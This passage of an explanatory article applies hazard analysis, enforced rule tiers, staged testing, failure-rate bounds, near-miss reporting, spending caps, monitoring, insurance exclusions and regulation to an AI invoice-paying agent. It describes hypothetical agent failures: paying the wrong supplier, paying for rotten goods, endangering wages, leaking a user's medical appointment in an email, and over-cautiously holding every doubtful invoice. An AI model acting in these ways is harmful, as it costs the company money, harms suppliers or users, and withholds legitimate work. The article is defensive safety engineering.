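| Bank connection | Loses a confirmation | The agent may pay twice | A clerk, at the end of the month |
| Delivery record | Omits the condition of the goods | The agent pays for rotten timber | The workshop, which may not tell accounts |

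This works well for hazards that people know about but no rule covers. To fill in the last column, the analyst has to talk to the people who do the work, and one of them will probably mention the rotten timber.

Starting from a failed part works less well when the harm comes from a combination of parts. The supplier search, the ledger and the bank connection all worked correctly in the week that wages were missed, so the analyst has no failure to trace.

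### An STPA table for "issue payment"

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents where every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes four steps: defining the losses and hazards to prevent, diagramming who controls what, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out how each could come about.

The furniture maker might list three hazards: money goes to someone the company doesn't owe (H1), the account cannot cover an essential payment (H2), and a supplier waits past the due date for payment (H3). In the diagram, the finance director sets limits for the agent, and the agent sends payment orders to the bank. Bank confirmations, ledger entries and suppliers' emails come back as feedback.

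A control action is unsafe if it will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The handbook lists four ways this can happen and calls the list provably complete: the controller fails to provide the action, provides it when it shouldn't, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies these four ways to "issue payment", with a separate row for wrong amounts.

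| Agent's action | Unsafe context | Hazard | Constraint on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not issue payment | A correct invoice is due today | H3 | Pay by the due date or alert a clerk |
| Issues payment | The payee is not the supplier named on the order | H1 | Pay only if payee and order agree |
| Issues full payment | Some of the goods are missing or rotten | H1 | Pay only for goods the workshop has accepted |
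| Issues payment too early | The balance would fall below the next wage bill | H2 | Wait until the wages have gone out |
| Continues a regular payment too long | The contract behind it has ended | H1 | Stop the payment when the contract ends |

The row on missing payments is there to discourage excessive caution. An agent that held every doubtful invoice would never pay the wrong supplier, but it could leave a legitimate supplier without money.

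The row on the wrong payee describes the Harlow mix-up. Its context must state what is true, not what the agent believes. "The agent thinks Harlow Packing sent the invoice" doesn't belong there because it is a possible cause, and the fourth step covers causes. "The company loses £38,400" doesn't belong there either, because it is a result and nobody could derive a constraint from it.

Because a payment has an amount, the analyst also considers payments that are too high or too low. That leads to the row on missing or rotten goods, which turns the clerks' unwritten habit into a rule.

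No single early payment endangers the money for wages, but several together can. The row on early payment accounts for this because the context of each payment includes the balance left after earlier ones.

The last row applies only to recurring payments, such as a monthly lease. A single payment has no duration, so the analyst would mark this type as not applicable.

An existing safeguard is no reason to leave out a row, because it may fail or not suit the situation. The £50,000 approval limit, for example, did not stop the Harlow payment.

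In the fourth step, the analyst works backwards from each row to its possible causes. The agent might pay the wrong Harlow because it ignores the second search result. The supplier's reminder might arrive two weeks too late. The necessary feedback may not exist, because the bank confirms only that the money has gone. These causes need different fixes. The analyst also considers correct commands that go wrong on the way, such as a payment order that never reaches the bank.

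*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can help anticipate, so the method can uncover some hazards that nobody had thought of. But even if the four types of unsafe action are complete, no list of contexts is, and somebody still has to think of cases such as an invoice that contains a contract.

### Turning the analysis into enforced rules

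A constraint listed in a table still has to be enforced. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to agents and translates its results into rules that separate software can enforce. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. It is allowed to read the calendar and to send emails, and no attacker is involved.

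The rules have four tiers, which the furniture maker could use as follows:

- Blocklist: the software refuses any payment whose payee differs from the supplier on the order.
- Mustlist: after every change of bank details, the agent must notify a clerk.
- Allowlist: small payments with a matching order and delivery go through without a prompt.
- Confirmation: a person decides about ambiguous or high-stakes payments.

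The mustlist is useful against omissions, such as the referral that an agent recorded in its notes but never sent.

Doshi and colleagues tested the calendar rules in Alloy, a program that searches a mathematical model for sequences that break a rule. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. With them, it searched every sequence up to a set length and found no leak. The agent could still reschedule meetings and email the participants. The test used a model of an agent rather than a working one. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so it fails if nobody has marked the appointment as private.

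A language model could draft much of such an analysis, but the tool itself needs checking, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). The study applied STPA to a tool of this kind and found hazards such as an altered system description that steers the results, or a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

### Testing in stages

Paper analysis finds only what the analysts think to look for, so a company should also observe the agent at work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend four stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The paper, from Australia's Gradient Institute, is about groups of agents within one organisation, but the stages also suit a single agent:

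1. Simulation: the agent handles simplified cases in a virtual environment, such as invoices from invented suppliers.
2. Sandbox: it works under realistic conditions, such as last year's invoices and a test bank, in complete isolation from live systems.
3. Pilot: it pays a few real suppliers under extra controls and closer supervision.
4. Full deployment: it does the whole job, while staff monitor known failures and have a way to report new ones.

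In a simulation, the company can deliberately introduce faults, such as dropped bank confirmations or a second agent that malfunctions. Reid and colleagues consider this a better way to find rare failures than repeating ordinary runs many times. But simulations tend to be shorter and tidier than the real job, with fewer tools. Pilots can also be misleading, because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

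To allow for such differences, the paper suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If the agent fails in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs and the company chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for 1 failure in 100 runs. If the agent never fails in simulation, the factor adds no margin because the estimate remains zero.

### What a clean test record can rule out

By the rule of three, a record without failures still gives an upper limit. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

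(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 1 in 1,000. The test cannot show that the true rate is lower, and an agent with exactly that rate would still pass about 5% of the time. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs would pass 22% of the time, and would then get about 24 of the furniture maker's 48,000 yearly payments wrong. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean runs, or more than six years of invoices.

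A safety factor makes more sense when applied to this bound. After the 3,000 clean runs, a factor of 5 means planning for up to 1 failure in 200.

Repeated cases weaken the evidence. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 invoices processed 30 times each, the runs cover only 100 different invoices, so the bound on the share of invoices that the agent gets wrong is closer to 3/100, or 3%.

Changing the agent further weakens the evidence from earlier runs. Reid and colleagues point out that when a company rewords the instructions or adds a tool, it is effectively testing a different agent. The same surely applies to a new model. The old runs may still be informative if the change was small, but the formula no longer gives a valid bound for the new agent.

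An agent can pass every test run and still cause harm. If the test checks only the payee and the amount, it won't detect that the agent has accepted a five-year contract.

### Learning from near misses

A company can learn about a hazard before it causes a loss if staff report near misses. Suppose the agent selects the wrong supplier 50 times a year, and clerks or suppliers correct the error 49 times. If nobody reports those 49 errors, the company learns from one case a year instead of 50. NASA has collected such reports confidentially from American pilots since 1976.

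In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that covers near misses by AI agents. It defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's policies or controls. An unauthorised financial transaction can be one. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

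The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that use them. It recommends setting severity scores in advance, rehearsing the response, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. With such a channel, the unpaid supplier's reminders might have reached a clerk in time to recover the Harlow payment.

### Limits that work without a description of the harm

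Some measures reduce a loss even if nobody predicted how it would happen.

One approach is to treat every unclassified action as irreversible. If a software update gives the agent a new function for merging supplier records, only a person may use that function until somebody has judged whether the company can undo a merge.

Caps on amount and speed limit how much can go wrong before anyone notices:

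largest loss = cap per day × days until someone stops the agent.

If payments are capped at £60,000 a day and an error takes three working days to notice, the largest possible loss is £180,000, whatever the cause. The furniture maker has a reserve of £500,000, so it would have to notice the error within eight working days for the reserve to cover the loss. The same cap would have held back half of the £480,000 in early payments until Friday, although nobody was thinking about wages when they set it.

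A delay before a payment becomes final gives people time to object, and backups the agent can't access preserve data whatever leads the agent to delete it. A reserve pays for losses the other controls don't prevent.

Each of these measures covers only one kind of effect. Most of them would not stop the small-print contract, because paying an invoice is a classified action and the first payment may be small. A delay helps only if somebody reads the invoice in the meantime. The reserve might at least cover the minimum orders.

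### Monitoring for failures nobody predicted

Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at the Partnership on AI, and Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that restrictions alone are not enough because they assume a company can predict failures. They say monitoring is needed for the failures it can't predict. They also report that the share of agents' tools that can take action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

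The argument is convincing for rules that forbid a specific action, but less so for a spending cap, which works even if nobody predicted the cause. Whoever sets up monitoring also needs some idea of what to look for. A monitor that tracks only unfamiliar payees would miss the early payments, while one that compares each day's total with a normal day's would flag them, even if nobody had worked out why they matter.

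Srikumar and Nguyen acknowledge that keeping a record of every model call and tool call soon becomes impractical for a bank, and that reviewers already struggle with the number of alerts. Anthropic found that one set of real-time checks on its models' output added more than 20% to running costs. It later cut the added cost to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and the expensive one only on suspicious cases.

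Srikumar and Nguyen, like the Partnership on AI's 2025 report, advise companies to match monitoring to the risk. They cite network security, where companies may record only one in every 1,000 packets of data. That rate would suit the invoice agent's searches but not its payments, because it would almost certainly miss a single wrong transfer. The furniture maker should record every payment and every change to a supplier's details, and can sample the rest.

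### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance can also cover a harm that nobody described in advance. An ordinary liability policy covers broad types of injury and damage to other people unless an exclusion applies, but insurers are now adding exclusions for AI.

Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the form can remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that create text or code, so it would apply to the language model in an invoice agent.

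Some insurers go further. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" AI exclusion, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that absolute exclusions could exclude almost any AI-related claim, including a claim about something a virtual agent said. Jones Day adds that cyber or property insurance may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

Nobody seems to know how common the exclusions are. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July even Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Carrier Management (2026) expected this to remain unclear at least until companies began renewing their policies. In November, Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) reported Erin Kenneally's view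 that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers the evidence to price AI risks, so she has an interest in the gap in cover.

Some British insurers are starting to state explicitly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad tool calls and insure the remaining risk.

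The exclusions would not affect the £38,400, because general liability insurance covers harm to others, not money the company sends to the wrong place. They could matter if the agent falsely told other suppliers that Harlow Packaging was insolvent. Before renewing, the furniture maker could describe both cases to its insurer and ask it to confirm in writing which policy, if any, would cover each.

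### What Article 9 and NIST require

The European Union's AI Act will require a risk management system for high-risk AI from providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must identify "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system is in use.

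Under the Act, a provider must therefore keep looking for hazards but need not predict every one. It must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. By the rule of three, a provider that chose a threshold of 1 failure in 10,000 runs would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure.

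The July amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). An agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside these categories, and Article 9 does not cover the risk of a purely financial loss to the furniture maker.

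In the United States, NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. On 20 October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed a general concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no finished version for agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

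NIST is also working on how agents identify themselves and receive permissions. The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper on the subject, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST series, appeared in late October. Better identification would help a company limit and trace what an agent does, but wouldn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Like the guidance on incidents, this work does not require a private company to make that judgement.

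### Whether caution removes the benefit

If an agent has to stop whenever nobody has classified an action, a company may doubt that the agent was worth buying. POLAR's reversibility check reduced the task performance of some of the strongest models. Doshi and colleagues also accept that firm guarantees may make agents less autonomous and less useful.

How much time a company loses depends on how often the rules interrupt the work. The furniture maker's agent makes about 24,000 tool calls a month. If 1% of them are unclassified and each takes a clerk five minutes, the total is 20 hours a month, compared with about 333 hours if clerks spent five minutes on each of the 4,000 invoices. As clerks classify the most common actions, the unclassified share might fall to 0.1%, which would take two hours a month.

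The four tiers let routine actions through and show people only those that could cause a loss, which makes people more likely to read the prompts.

The objection is stronger when an agent is valuable because it takes irreversible actions quickly. A hospital might want an agent to order an urgent drug at night because no doctor is free to approve it. Doshi and colleagues conclude that in some high-stakes settings a company should give an agent very little autonomy or not use one at all. The hospital could still have the agent prepare the order and page the doctor on call, which saves some time and leaves the decision with someone who can question the dose.
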